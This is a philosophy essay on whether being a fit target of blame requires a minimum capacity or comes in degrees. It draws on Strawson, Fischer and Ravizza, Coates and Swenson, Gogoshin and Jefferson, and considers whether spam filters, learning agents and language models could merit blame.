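# Does Blameworthiness Have a Threshold or Come in Degrees? Spam Filters, Reinforcement-Learning Agents and Language Models

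## Why does blame meant to change behaviour raise the question of what can be blamed?

Blame is a negative response to someone or something for what it did. It can take the form of resentment, rebuke or withdrawn trust, and it can be silent. Philosophers who ask what justifies blame, and who is open to it, have mostly considered human beings, with small children and people with severe mental illness as the hard cases. Machines that learn from correction raise the same question. A spam filter sorts mail differently after a user marks a message as junk. A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns which actions to take from numerical rewards and penalties, chooses differently after a penalty. A frontier language model, one of the most capable current systems trained on text and then on feedback, may apologise and revise its answer when a user complains. If the point of blame is to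 improve what happens next, it is not obvious why any of these systems should not be open to blame.

People blame the weather for a closed road, but Brink and Nelkin set that use of the word aside in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*. They are interested in the blame that goes with a kind of blameworthiness only responsible agents have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* similarly separates causal from moral responsibility. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect has caused it, but she may well not be to blame for it.

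Someone is blameworthy for an act when she merits blame for it. A fit target of blame is the kind of thing that can be blameworthy at all. Most adults are fit targets but are blameworthy for very little of what they do.

In *Freedom and Resentment*, the British philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962) sorted the pleas people make on one another's behalf into two groups, which philosophers now follow Gary Watson in calling excuses and exemptions. Excuses, such as "He didn't mean to" and "He was pushed", are reasons not to resent someone for a particular injury, though he remains a fit target for blame in general. Exemptions, such as "He's only a child", are reasons to suspend resentment and related attitudes towards someone altogether, because he is not a fit target. Towards exempt agents people take what Strawson called the objective attitude, and see them as something "to be managed or handled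 or cured or trained". Engineers also usually speak of training machine-learning systems, and anyone who says that it makes no sense to blame a spam filter is claiming an exemption for it.

### Merited, useful, permissible

Suppose a colleague passes on something you told her in confidence, knowing that she should not. Whether she deserves blame depends on what she did and whether she has an excuse. Even if she deserves it, blaming her may do no good, because she is leaving the firm tomorrow or thinks so little of you that a rebuke would only harden her. And if you leaked one of her secrets last month, it would be hypocritical of you to blame her. Brink and Nelkin use counterproductive and hypocritical blame to show that a person can be blameworthy even when blaming her would be inappropriate. Blame can also be useful when it is undeserved. For example, a coach who shouts at a blameless player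 may get a better second half from the whole team.

Forward-looking views justify blame by its good effects on later conduct or on people's moral capacities. Moritz Schlick defended such a view in 1930, arguing that to ask who is responsible is to ask where a motive has to be applied for punishment and reward to work. The difficulty for these views is to explain merit, and what makes something a fit target for blame, in terms of effects alone.

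### Smart's two schoolboys

The best-known attempt is by the philosopher J. J. C. Smart. In *Free-Will, Praise and Blame* (Smart 1961), he describes two boys who neglect their schoolwork. One of them, Tommy, is so stupid that threats, promises and punishments don't make him any less likely to neglect it again. The other is lazy, and threats and rewards do change his behaviour, so holding him responsible has a clear practical point that holding Tommy responsible lacks. Jefferson (2019) quotes the passage in *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited* and takes Smart's moral to be that an agent only needs to be open to the influence of praise and blame to be responsible.

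Smart's view was appealing partly because it required no special freedom of the will. He granted that environment alone may determine whether the lazy boy does his homework. But the threatening schoolmaster is part of that environment, so the threat can change the outcome. Blame can therefore still serve a purpose even if determinism is true and past events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. The view still has defenders. *Get Smart* (2021) combines a theory of responsibility as influenceability with the claim that each act of blame is justified by its consequences. It responds to the objections that this permits blaming innocent people, permits manipulation and misses what people mean by desert.

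Strawson's lecture contains the most famous complaint against this way of thinking, though its footnote cites an earlier writer, P. H. Nowell-Smith, rather than Smart. Strawson gives the sharpest wording to an imagined "pessimist", who thinks that responsibility is lost if determinism is true. The pessimist objects that success in regulating behaviour is "not even the right sort of basis" for moral condemnation as people understand it. Strawson did not accept the pessimist's demand that determinism be false, but he agreed that something had been left out. If someone treads on my hand in contempt, I resent the contempt, and I may not have thought about whether my resentment will make him tread more carefully. A theory that mentions only the effects of blame leaves out the attitude that blame expresses.

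This objection may do less damage than its reputation suggests. Strawson also wrote that it is "far from wrong" to stress how well such practices regulate behaviour, and that people may have good reason to drop or modify a practice when their beliefs about its effects turn out false. *Optimism About Moral Responsibility* accordingly reads him as finding a gap in the forward-looking account, not as rejecting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further criticism from R. Jay Wallace, who argues that blame focuses on the wrongdoer, while a concern with good outcomes extends to anyone the response might influence. He adds that, in exceptional cases, this concern could favour treating a known innocent as guilty.

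Owners scold a dog to discourage it from stealing food, and the scolding often works, but in doing so they do not hold the dog responsible. Jefferson reports the criticism that Smart's account makes it hard to distinguish holding someone responsible from operant conditioning, the shaping of behaviour by reward and punishment. The lazy boy and the dog both respond to threats, so if responding to threats is enough for responsibility, the dog is responsible too.

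### The overextension objection

The dog is only the first step. Call anything whose later behaviour can be changed by feedback on its earlier behaviour a modifiable system. The overextension objection is that a forward-looking justification makes every modifiable system a fit target of blame:

1. What justifies blaming something is the good effect of the blame on its later behaviour.
2. If such an effect would justify blaming a thing, that thing is a fit target of blame.
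3. A suitable negative response can improve the later behaviour of any modifiable system.
4. So every modifiable system is a fit target of blame.
5. Thermostats and spam filters are modifiable systems.
6. So thermostats and spam filters are fit targets of blame.

Someone who wakes in a cold bedroom recalibrates the thermostat, and the next night is warmer. A user who finds an invitation in the junk folder marks it as wanted mail, and the filter becomes less likely to divert similar messages. In each case, responding to a failure improves what happens later, but few people will accept that either device can therefore merit blame. Someone could say that blaming just is correcting, but then only things that nobody can correct would be exempt from blame. Toddlers and dogs can be corrected, so they would not be exempt.

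On Smart's analysis, to hold someone responsible is to suppose that he would have refrained if he had been given a motive to do so. A thermostat has no motives, and turning a dial doesn't supply one to anything. Whether this is a good reason to deny premise 3, the claim that a negative response of the relevant sort can improve any modifiable system, depends on what counts as a motive. If a motive is any input that shifts behaviour in the desired direction, the spam filter has motives too. If having a motive requires wanting and fearing, the dog has motives and the filter doesn't, but responsibility then depends partly on a psychological capacity, when influenceability alone was supposed to settle it.

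One can also attack premise 2, which infers the status of blame's target from the justification of blame. Manuel Vargas, a contemporary defender of forward-looking blame, justifies practices of blame by their effects but uses a separate test, based on an agent's capacities, for whether the agent is responsible. Jefferson reports that Victoria McGeer, who also defends forward-looking blame, worries that its general usefulness might then justify holding someone responsible who fails that test.

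### Blame that builds moral agency

The most influential repair changes premise 1, the claim about which effects matter. Richard Arneson, Vargas and McGeer all hold, in different ways, that the purpose of blame is to develop people's sensitivity to moral reasons and their willingness to act on them, as well as to improve their conduct. Suppose someone rebukes a man for leaving the shared kitchen filthy. On Smart's theory, the rebuke succeeds if he cleans up from then on to avoid another row. On the later theories, it succeeds fully only if he cleans up because he has come to see that other people have to cook there.

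These theorists also moved the justification from single acts of blame to the practice as a whole, which is justified if it makes people more responsive to moral considerations than the alternatives would. Vargas notes that a burst of indignation may influence nobody and still have its place, because the prevalence of such attitudes keeps the whole system working. People therefore need not have improvement in mind when they blame, and Jefferson argues that they may do better without it, since relationships would suffer if everyone treated every reproach as a lesson. This partly answers Strawson, because resentment can remain a response to contempt or ill will while its long-run effects explain why it is worth keeping. Some of his followers will not be satisfied, because they think that only the agent's conduct and motives, and never the results of reacting to them, can make blame appropriate.

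The repair addresses the comparison with dog training. Owners who scold a dog want only to change its behaviour and do not expect it to understand why stealing food is wrong. If blame aims at understanding, it has no proper use on anything that cannot understand, including dogs and thermostats.

But this depends on how much "sensitivity to moral reasons" demands. Vargas does not require people to be conscious of the considerations that move them, or to recognise those considerations as moral. That seems right for people, many of whom act decently on a feeling they could not put into words. It also weakens the condition, and the weaker the condition is, the closer it comes to a mere disposition to behave well, which training might produce in a machine. So a forward-looking theorist who wants to exclude spam filters and take a defensible position on language models has to state which capacities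 matter and how much of them a system needs.

### Three capacities and two answers

Flexibility is how widely a system can change its behaviour across situations and in response to feedback. A cook who hears that the soup was too salty is flexible if he then uses less salt in the stew as well and starts tasting before he serves, and much less flexible if he only salts that one soup less. Tommy, whom no threat or promise can move, has almost no flexibility about schoolwork.

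Norm representation is having an internal state that stands for a rule or standard as something to be met, beyond a habit of conforming to it. Two guests take off their shoes at the door, one without thinking, out of a habit from home, and the other knowing that this household has a rule. The difference is visible when something goes wrong. If the second guest finds herself on the carpet in her boots, she goes back and takes them off, because someone who represents the rule can notice that she has broken it, and someone who only has the habit can't.

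An agent is sensitive to reasons when considerations for or against an action change what it does, so that a sound complaint affects it differently from a baseless one. Suppose a neighbour who plays loud music at midnight turns it down when told that a baby is trying to sleep next door, but not when told that people of his sort should not own a stereo. Another neighbour turns the music down whenever anyone bangs on the wall, whatever the grievance. Both are easy to influence, which is enough for Smart's purposes, but only the first is sensitive to reasons, because he weighs the complaint.

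All three capacities vary, between people and over a single life. Strawson described the upbringing of young children as "a border-line, penumbral area" in which parents' attitudes shift gradually from management towards full involvement, even though his division of pleas invites a clean line between those who are open to blame and those who are exempt. People who accept this variation can still disagree about what it means for blame. On a threshold view, a system is a fit target of blame only if its capacities reach a certain minimum. On a graded view, being a fit target comes in degrees, so a system with a little of these capacities may be a fit target to a correspondingly small degree.

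## What minimum must a system meet on a threshold view?

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give the best-known account of the minimum in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), which sets out the control a person must have over an action to be morally responsible for it. They adopt Strawson's idea that a responsible agent is an apt target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, so their conditions for responsibility are also conditions for being an apt target of blame.

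### Judging the process that produced the act

Asking whether the agent would have acted differently given a good enough reason is not an adequate test, as a story by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt shows. In the basic form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones is deciding whether to do something. Black wants him to do it, and will take over Jones's deliberation if Jones shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones decides on his own to do it, and Black never steps in. Jones seems responsible for what he did, but he would have done it whatever reasons he had against it, because Black would have made sure of it.

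Fischer and Ravizza conclude that one should test the mechanism, the process that actually led to the action. Jones acted on his ordinary deliberation, so one holds that deliberation fixed, leaves Black out, and asks what Jones would have done if the reasons had been different. If Black had stepped in, a different mechanism would have produced the action, and that case is irrelevant to the mechanism Jones used. The test applies to each act separately, so the same woman may pass it when she acts on reflection and fail it when she acts under hypnosis.

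Holding the mechanism fixed also separates responding to reasons from being modifiable. When the owner of the cold bedroom recalibrates the thermostat, it does better the next night only because he has changed the mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza ask whether the first night's mechanism would have responded to a reason that night. This question is harder for a system that learns continuously, because it is not obvious whether feedback replaces the mechanism or is part of how it works. The theory needs a rule for when two mechanisms count as the same, and Michael McKenna, a sympathetic critic, was still working on one in 2005.

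### Recognising reasons in a pattern

The mechanism has to be receptive to reasons, which means that an agent acting on it recognises considerations for and against what he is doing. Recognising one reason is not enough. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson 2012) adapts an example of Fischer and Ravizza's about a man called Eric who is thinking of buying a $1,000 ticket to the Super Bowl. Eric counts the price as a reason not to buy the ticket. But he would not count a price of $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000 as a reason, so he has not understood what it is for a ticket to be expensive.

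Fischer and Ravizza therefore require an understandable pattern. Someone who finds one reason sufficient should also find a stronger reason of the same kind sufficient. They suggest imagining a sane and reasonable interviewer who knows the agent's beliefs and values and asks what he would do in various cases. The interviewer need not share those values. A man who refuses on principle to pay more than $50 for any sporting event, and then gives $5,000 to a home for retired donkeys, is unusual, but his answers form an understandable pattern, unlike Eric's.

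A system would not meet the threshold just by responding to more reasons of the wrong sort. McKenna describes a woman whose treatment of a man would change only if he were wearing a Yankees cap, had just been singing a Beatles song, or smelled of garlic. She responds to several things, but the pattern is still perverse. Fischer and Ravizza call this the "problem of strange patterns". *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* illustrates it with a shoplifter who would have refrained in one possible situation but still does not seem responsible.

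Some of the reasons must also be moral. Someone who notices every risk to himself but cannot see another person's loss as a reason for anything fails the test, however clever he is.

### Reacting to one reason in one possible situation

The mechanism must also be reactive, meaning that it leads the agent to act on the reasons he recognises. Fischer and Ravizza require only that there be at least one possible situation in which the same mechanism is at work and the agent has a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it.

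Coates and Swenson show how little this is. Marcia has promised to pick you up at the airport, but she is depressed and can't get off the couch. She knows she ought to come, and says that she has been letting all her friends down lately, so her recognition of reasons has a clear pattern. If someone credible rang to say that she would win a million dollars by leaving the flat for an hour, she would probably go. She would also go if the building were on fire. Either is enough, so she passes, and she is responsible to some degree for leaving you stranded. (Coates and Swenson go on to argue that she is less responsible than a friend who stayed at home to watch a film, which is a claim about degrees above the minimum.)

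The condition on recognising reasons requires much more structure than the condition on reacting to them, because an equally strict condition on reacting would excuse people for the very thing they are blamed for. A man who sees that he should repay his sister, but year after year spends the money on something else, shows no regular pattern of acting on the reasons he sees, so a strict condition would excuse him. A strict condition on recognition doesn't have this problem, because someone who cannot see why he should repay her is a much better candidate for exemption.

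Alfred Mele objected that the condition is too weak. He imagined Fred, whose agoraphobia is so strong that he has not left his house in ten years, despite everything his family has offered him. Fred misses his daughter's wedding. He is even more afraid of fire than of going outdoors, so if his house had been burning that day, he would have left and attended. Fred therefore meets the condition, but Mele doubts that he is responsible for missing the wedding.

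Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred passes and say that he differs importantly from a marionette or a person with truly irresistible urges. They add that being responsible does not entail being blameworthy, since people are also responsible for morally neutral acts. They consider Fred an apt target but would not be inclined to blame him for staying at home. They hold that "reactivity is all of a piece", so a mechanism that can react to the fire can also react to the wedding. Fischer has since said that the mechanism need only be "keyed to" the incentive the agent actually had. He grants that, if determinism is true, the agent himself could not have acted on it.

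The distinction between being responsible and being blameworthy is sound, but it is hard to believe that if Fred's mechanism can react to one reason, it can react to any. His family has pleaded with him for ten years, which is decent evidence that the mechanism that would get him out of the house in a fire would not get him out for a wedding. McKenna proposed that the mechanism must react in more than one possible situation, though still not across as wide and regular a range as receptivity requires. He admits that saying how much weaker reactivity may be is "a tall order", and suggests making it just strong enough to escape cases like Fred's. That would probably give better verdicts, but it uses our judgments about the cases to set the threshold, which was supposed to help us judge them.

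### Seeing oneself as a fair target

The mechanism must be the agent's own as well as responsive. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, explains that people make their mechanisms their own by acquiring certain beliefs, typically through a moral education. They come to believe that their choices make a difference to the world, and that they are fair targets for other people's reactions to those choices.

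Mele also imagined Phil, a philosopher who has concluded after long reflection that nobody is ever responsible for anything, and who therefore does not think himself a fair target for resentment. Fischer and Ravizza reply that he is not one. They compare him to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken and is passive about where the boat goes. They concede that this is among the most contentious parts of their view, and it is difficult to accept that a man could escape resentment by coming to believe that nobody is responsible.

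Some who accept the rest of the theory reject its requirement about history. Agule (2017), in *Responsibility, Reasons-responsiveness, and History*, argues that an agent is responsible if and only if she has the capacities to recognise reasons and act on them at the time, and that her history matters only as an explanation of those capacities or evidence for them. The disagreement would matter a good deal for an artificial system, which has no childhood and may have no settled view of itself. On Agule's account, neither lack would count directly against its being responsible.

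### Three other minimums

In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), R. Jay Wallace requires the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to govern one's own conduct by them. Both are powers of the person to respond to moral reasons, so it is irrelevant that a fire would drive Fred out of doors. Fred must be able to leave the house because his daughter wants him to, and it seems that he can't. If reactivity really were all of a piece, Fischer and Ravizza's condition would be close to Wallace's on this point. If it isn't, Wallace requires more.

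Christian List, a philosopher who works on group agency, set out three conditions with artificial systems in mind. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) reports them as moral agency, knowledge and control. For moral agency, the system must be able to make normative judgements about its choices and respond correctly to those judgements. For knowledge, it must be able to get the information it needs to make them. For control, it must have enough control to choose between its options.

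List builds these conditions on a thinner notion of an agent, which Altehenger and Menges set out in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (2024). A minimal agent has states that represent how things are and states that work as goals, and it pursues those goals by acting on the world in light of its representations. Altehenger and Menges point out that toddlers, psychopaths and many animals are agents in this sense, and it remains an open question whether any of them can be blameworthy. So the normative judgements must account for most of the difference between fit targets of blame and everything else that has goals.

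List thinks a corporation can make such judgements through its compliance department and ethics committee. Although an artificial system may have no members who understand moral reasons, as a committee does, List sees no reason in principle why one could not meet the conditions, and treats which systems do as an empirical question. The conditions do not include consciousness. List holds that currently feasible artificial systems lack consciousness, and therefore lack the moral protections that go with it, but treats this as separate from whether they can be responsible.

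Gogoshin sets the lowest threshold of the four. She argues that an agent is morally responsible if it can reliably behave in line with the norms of its social environment, whatever its reasons. She bases this on how people actually praise and blame, which she thinks depends almost entirely on conduct. People cannot observe one another's motives and seldom ask why someone did the right thing, so a man who helps in order to impress bystanders gets the same praise as one who cares. When people do ask, usually after a wrong, the answers are often rationalisations.

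Gogoshin makes a similar point about what blame does. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match, and the friend resents it. The resentment gives him a new reason to behave better, because being resented hurts. But breaking the promise would have been wrong even if nobody had resented it. Gogoshin concludes that blame shapes behaviour by making wrongdoing painful, and that it cannot directly make anyone more sensitive to the moral reason itself. This challenges Vargas and McGeer, who hold that the point of blame is to produce that sensitivity. If human practice neither detects nor produces anything deeper than reliable conduct, then a robot that reliably follows moral rules, supposing someone can build one, meets the standard people actually apply to each other.

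Gogoshin's observations about motives are mostly right, but her conclusion does not follow from them. A doctor who can observe only a temperature and a rash still treats the infection. Likewise, people who can observe only conduct may still be responding to the motives they think lie behind it, and the way we treat excuses suggests that they are. If I walk off with your coat, you may be furious until you see that mine is identical and hanging on the next peg. My behaviour is the same as a thief's, but your response changes because your view of my reasons has changed. Gogoshin allows that people look into motives after a wrong, but says that this bears more on punishment than on their first reaction. Yet withdrawing that reaction is surely part of the practice of blame too.

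Gogoshin holds that adults who persistently break moral norms lack the capacity for reliable conformity, and so are not responsible, although people treat them as if they were. This result is odd, because she sets out to derive the standard from actual practice, yet her conclusion contradicts how people treat those they blame most.

### How the four compare

The order from highest to lowest is roughly the one in the table.

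| Minimum | Who or what passes | Who or what fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace: grasp moral reasons and govern oneself by them | Most adults | Small children; people who cannot appreciate moral reasons; probably Fred |
| Fischer and Ravizza: recognise reasons in a pattern, react to at least one, and see oneself as a fair target | Most adults, including Marcia and Fred | People acting under hypnosis or on irresistible urges; agents blind to moral reasons; Phil |
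| List: judge one's choices by norms and respond correctly, with knowledge and control | Most adults; corporations with working ethical procedures; any artificial system that does the same | Toddlers and animals, if they have goals but cannot assess them by norms |
| Gogoshin: reliably conform to social norms | Most adults; robots that reliably follow moral rules | Adults who persistently break moral norms |

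The order in the middle of the table is debatable. List requires a system to respond correctly to its own judgements, which seems to demand more than reacting to one reason in one possible situation. I have put List lower because a set of procedures can satisfy List's conditions without anything in the system regarding itself as a fair target.

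## How can a system be a fit target of blame to a degree?

Two people can both pass the minimum, do the same wrong and still merit different amounts of blame. Coates and Swenson compare Thomas and Marcia, who were each due to collect you from the airport and didn't turn up. Marcia's depression kept her on the couch. Thomas says he knew he ought to come, but one of his favourite films was on and he didn't feel like going out. Marcia's explanation should soften your reaction, although it may not excuse her altogether. Thomas's gives you no reason to soften and may well make you angrier, because he put a film he had already seen many times ahead of his promise to you.

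Fischer and Ravizza's test cannot explain the difference, because Thomas passes it too. Like Marcia, he would have left the flat for the million dollars or because of the fire. According to Coates and Swenson, Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility as all or nothing and let only blameworthiness vary. Coates and Swenson think responsibility varies too, depending on the same control over one's actions that Fischer and Ravizza used to set the minimum for it. On their view, an agent with weaker control is less responsible and less to blame for what she does, even when her act is no better than someone else's.

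### How remote is the situation in which Marcia comes?

Coates and Swenson accept the natural view that Marcia is less to blame because getting off the couch was harder for her. They explain "harder" in terms of possible worlds rather than the strength of the causes holding her back, because the causal pressure on Thomas may have been just as great. Possible worlds are complete ways things could have been, and some are more like the actual world than others. The philosopher David Lewis used this likeness to explain claims about what would have happened. "If it had rained, they would have cancelled the match" is true if they cancel the match in the rainy world that is most like ours.

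How responsible an agent is for an act depends on the way of deciding that led to it. In some possible worlds, that same way of deciding leads the agent to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. The more similar the nearest of these worlds is to the actual one, the more responsible the agent is. Thomas would have come if he had felt slightly less lazy or if there had been something duller on television, so his nearest such world is very close. Marcia's depression left her not wanting to do anything, and would have done so in a wide range of other circumstances. Only something like the fire or the prize would have moved her, and those worlds are very different from the actual one.

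How alike two possible worlds are depends on more than how many facts they share. Coates and Swenson borrow an example about a man who climbs El Capitan, the cliff in Yosemite, without falling. In one alternative world, he slips, gravity fails for a moment and he floats to the top. In another, he slips and falls to his death. The first may share more facts with the actual world, since he reaches the top in both, but it breaks a law of nature, so the second is closer. Coates and Swenson admit that they have no complete account of likeness, and that one has to judge it as a whole and in context.

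Critics have objected that distance between worlds depends on things that have nothing to do with the agent. Suppose the wiring in Marcia's building is so bad that the building nearly caught fire that afternoon. The world in which she runs out of the flat is then quite close, but bad wiring doesn't make her more to blame for leaving you at the airport.

Coates and Swenson's discussion of cases like Frankfurt's suggests the start of a reply. Two people commit murder, each led to it by the same sort of causes. A neuroscientist is standing by to make sure that one of them goes through with it, but never has to intervene. The world in which that murderer holds back is much more remote, yet the two seem equally to blame. Coates and Swenson conclude that only the chain of causes leading to the act should count when comparing worlds. Marcia's wiring played no part in keeping her on the couch, so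 they can ignore it too. They would then compare the causes that actually led her to stay with the causes that would have got her out, and ask how much would have had to change before she moved. That seems a better question, though it is still hard to answer precisely.

### A teenager and an adult rob a shop

Some differences in blame don't depend on how easily the agent would have acted otherwise. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, have each robbed a convenience store. Each would have held back if they had noticed that the shop had security cameras, and a sign on the door or a bit more attention would have been enough for them to notice. They react equally well to that reason, but most people would blame Alexandra less.

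Coates and Swenson attribute this to receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, which can vary in two ways. People can be sensitive to a wider or narrower range of reasons, and they can respond to reasons in a more or less intelligible pattern. Someone who knows about wine, for example, notices considerations that most buyers miss. Larry, who has very little spare money, thinks a $1,000 Super Bowl ticket is too expensive but has no objection to paying $500. He is less irrational than Eric, who objected to $1,000 but not to $1,001, but he makes less sense than someone on the same income who would also object to $500. Alexandra is a normal 14-year-old, so she meets the minimum, but she probably notices fewer moral reasons than Davis and applies them less consistently, because that takes experience she hasn't had yet.

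People who are worse at recognising reasons are often worse at acting on them too. Teenagers are also worse at controlling their impulses, and depression can dull a person's sense of what there is reason to do, so that a fine day no longer seems a reason to go for a walk. But a person can recognise a reason and still be unable to act on it. Coates and Swenson quote the writer Andrew Solomon, who wept during a depression because he saw perfectly well that he had reason to take a shower, and it seemed idiotic to him that he couldn't get up and take one.

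Coates and Swenson do not say how to weigh recognising reasons against acting on them. This leaves open whether someone who recognises nearly every moral reason but acts on few of them is more or less responsible than someone who recognises only a few but always acts on those. On their account, Thomas is more responsible than Marcia, and Davis is more responsible than Alexandra, but we cannot yet rank all four.

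### Can people be less to blame because they care less?

If people who see fewer moral reasons are less responsible, bigots may seem to receive too little blame. Some racists do not see that they have reason to treat everyone as equals, and they are among the people we resent most. Coates and Swenson answer part of this objection by considering how a person lost the ability to see such reasons. Suppose a woman could once see them clearly but repeatedly chose to dwell on hateful thoughts until she no longer could. She is responsible for her blindness, just as someone who ties himself to a chair is still bound by the obligations he can no longer meet. When the blindness has another cause, they accept that blame is milder. They think a racist in the American South before the Civil War was blameworthy, but less so than a racist today with the same attitudes.

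The verdict on the older racist is defensible, but Agule, who bases responsibility only on a person's capacities at the time of the act, could not use the reply about the past. That reply also leaves open a similar problem about acting on reasons. Suppose Thomas is so indifferent to you that nothing short of a fire would have got him out of the flat. The nearest world in which he goes out is then as remote as Marcia's, so on Coates and Swenson's account he should be as little to blame as she is. But surely his indifference makes him more to blame. Coates and Swenson could trace it to his earlier choices, as they do with the racist, but you might resent him just as much if he had always been indifferent.

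Hartford (2022), in *Difficulty & quality of will*, illustrates the same problem with the example of a promise to attend a friend's piano recital. If there is a snowstorm and you don't go, the difficulty of getting there counts in your favour. If it is a warm evening and you find it hard to go only because supporting your friends bores you, the difficulty doesn't count in your favour at all. Hartford argues that difficulty reduces blame only so far as it makes it doubtful that you cared too little. Someone who cares enough about a friend might stay at home in a snowstorm, but usually wouldn't on a warm evening.

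How much one has to care depends on the relationship. In the film *Force Majeure*, a father runs from what looks like an oncoming avalanche and leaves his wife and children behind. His wife has grounds for resenting him even though staying would have meant risking his life, but she would have no grounds for resenting a waiter who ran. This difference would be hard to explain if blame depended only on how hard it was to act well.

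Hartford distinguishes difficulties that cause objectionable attitudes from difficulties caused by them. Someone raised where it was very hard to learn that a practice was wrong may have picked up a bad attitude that reveals little about him, but someone who finds kindness hard because he despises people has no such excuse. This distinction fits the indifferent Thomas well, and it may help with some bigots too. But using it means judging people by how much they care about others, which the distance between possible worlds does not measure.

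### Effort, sacrifice and motive

Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, argues that how much blame someone merits can depend on how difficult it was to do the right thing and how great a sacrifice it required. She rejects Coates and Swenson's attempt to capture difficulty by measuring how well someone responds to reasons, because she thinks even a fine-grained measure would not capture it. In her view, Fischer and Ravizza's theory needs a further dimension.

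A single measure might not be enough. Suppose two friends both fail to collect you, and a slightly firmer reminder would have brought either of them. One had a car outside, while the other would have had to cross the city on crutches. They were equally close to coming, but the friend on crutches had a far better reason not to. Coates and Swenson could reply that the two had different reasons and so were not in comparable situations. Even so, the car and the crutches explain the difference in blame.

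A task can also be difficult without requiring extra effort. Hartford discusses von Kriegstein's case of Peter, a dying boy who asks his father to chop down a tree and build a huge bonfire with the wood, and asks his mother to hit two home runs in a softball match. She would be trying hard in the match anyway, so his wish requires no extra effort from her, but two home runs are difficult to hit. Neither parent manages it. The father is open to blame because he knew how to do it and only had to put in the work. The mother could have failed however much she wanted to succeed. Calling something difficult can mean that it took effort, that it meant giving something up, or that trying might not have been enough, and these don't all reduce blame by the same amount.

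Difficulty alone also doesn't account for the quality of the reasons on which someone acted. Suppose two tired people cancel a visit to a friend in hospital. One wants to finish making a birthday cake for her son, and the other is still annoyed about a bet he lost to the patient. Going may have been equally hard for both, but the man annoyed about the bet deserves more blame. Some philosophers therefore hold that the degree of someone's responsibility depends on both the difficulties she faced and how good her reasons were.

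Effort, sacrifice and motive mostly vary from one act to the next. The capacities that separate Alexandra from Davis belong more to the agent, so they come closer to making someone more or less of a fit target. But Coates and Swenson assume that both robbers have already passed the minimum. Their account doesn't apply to anything below it, so it gives no reason to think that a system with a little of the relevant capacity should be blamed a little.

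### Holding Jane partly responsible

Jefferson goes further and holds that being a fit target of blame, which she calls responsible agency, comes in degrees. Like Vargas, she justifies practices of blame by their effect on people's moral agency. She thinks this purpose also settles who is responsible, so she adds no separate test. On her view, a responsible agent is someone whose moral agency can develop or be maintained through being held responsible.

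The condition concerns what someone is like in general. A man who ignores your rebukes because he doesn't respect your moral opinions is still a responsible agent if other people's blame generally helps him to act better. Someone is not a responsible agent if blame could never teach them to see a moral reason. Jefferson thinks that such people are very rare and that it is controversial whether psychopaths are among them. If they are, we can still call them callous and may need to deter them with threats, but it makes no sense to expect them to see that they have done wrong.

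One objection concerns a very wise person who still has faults but whose moral development is complete. If blame could not improve her, she would seem not to be a fit target for it. Jefferson doubts that there are such people, because anyone who does wrong when she could have avoided it still has something to learn. If the wise person does wrong only when doing right would be extremely hard, the difficulty is what excuses her. The word "maintain" in Jefferson's definition also matters, because many adults learn little from blame but might behave worse if nobody ever held them accountable.

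Her main example of partial responsibility is a little girl called Jane, who has kicked a little boy called Jimmy. The adult in charge tells Jane that this was wrong, asks how she would feel if someone did it to her, and perhaps takes away her usual half hour of computer games that evening. Jane is less blameworthy than an adult would be for kicking Jimmy, and people respond with less punishment and resentment but more teaching. So partial blame isn't simply a smaller amount of the blame an adult would get.

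Philosophers often say that children are not yet responsible but that we hold them responsible anyway, because that is how they learn. Vargas can say this because he has a separate test. Jefferson cannot, because on her account only those who are responsible are fitting targets of the practice. She says instead that Jane is partly responsible and that we hold her partly responsible.

The way we excuse children gives Jefferson some support. If Jane tripped and accidentally kicked Jimmy, a sensible adult would not scold her. That looks like treating her as someone who merits blame for some acts and not for others. Vargas could reply that scolding a child for an accident is pointless because it would teach her nothing. But children complain that such scolding is unfair, and adults generally take the complaint seriously.

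Jefferson mentions a complication for her view, which is that adults who tell children off are often partly acting. They put on a stern face, without feeling resentment, so that the child understands that kicking people is serious. If it were all acting, it would be more natural to say that the child was learning the rules of blame before she was open to blame. Jefferson's view is more convincing about an eight-year-old, who can really hurt her parents by lying to them, than about a three-year-old.

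### What the degrees measure

Jefferson denies that responsibility is proportional to openness to influence, because children, who are much easier to influence than adults, would then be more responsible than their parents. She says that what matters is whether someone is open to moral considerations and can be moved by them to act.

This is the right answer about children, but it doesn't quite match Jefferson's definition, which asks whether being held responsible can develop or sustain someone's moral agency. A child usually has more to gain from this than an adult does. To conclude that the adult is more responsible, one has to measure how well each of them already responds to moral reasons. Jefferson therefore seems to need both ideas, with the capacity to benefit from being held responsible deciding whether someone is a responsible agent at all, and her response to moral reasons deciding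 how responsible she is.

Jefferson's view of the dead fits this reading. No one's blame can affect them, so she holds that, strictly speaking, they are no longer blameworthy, although they may have been when they were alive. Someone who was very sensitive to moral reasons all his life is not even slightly blameworthy after his death, because blame can no longer benefit him.

McGeer would avoid this mismatch if she used only levels of responsiveness to reasons. Jefferson reports that McGeer's 2015 paper gives a graded account of responsibility based on such levels. An account of that kind ranks adults above children because adults respond better to reasons, even though children have more to learn. A defender of such an account would still have to say what the lowest level is, and whether an agent at that level merits any blame.

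Jefferson gives dogs and one-year-olds as examples of creatures that merit no blame. She says dogs are not responsible agents because they cannot, even in principle, understand moral reasons. If a one-year-old hit someone, she would take the child's hand away and say "no", but she would not blame the child. She calls this response conditioning, and says it is right for children who are too young to have any idea that an action can be wrong. Yet she also stresses that managing behaviour is continuous with blaming people in the full sense.

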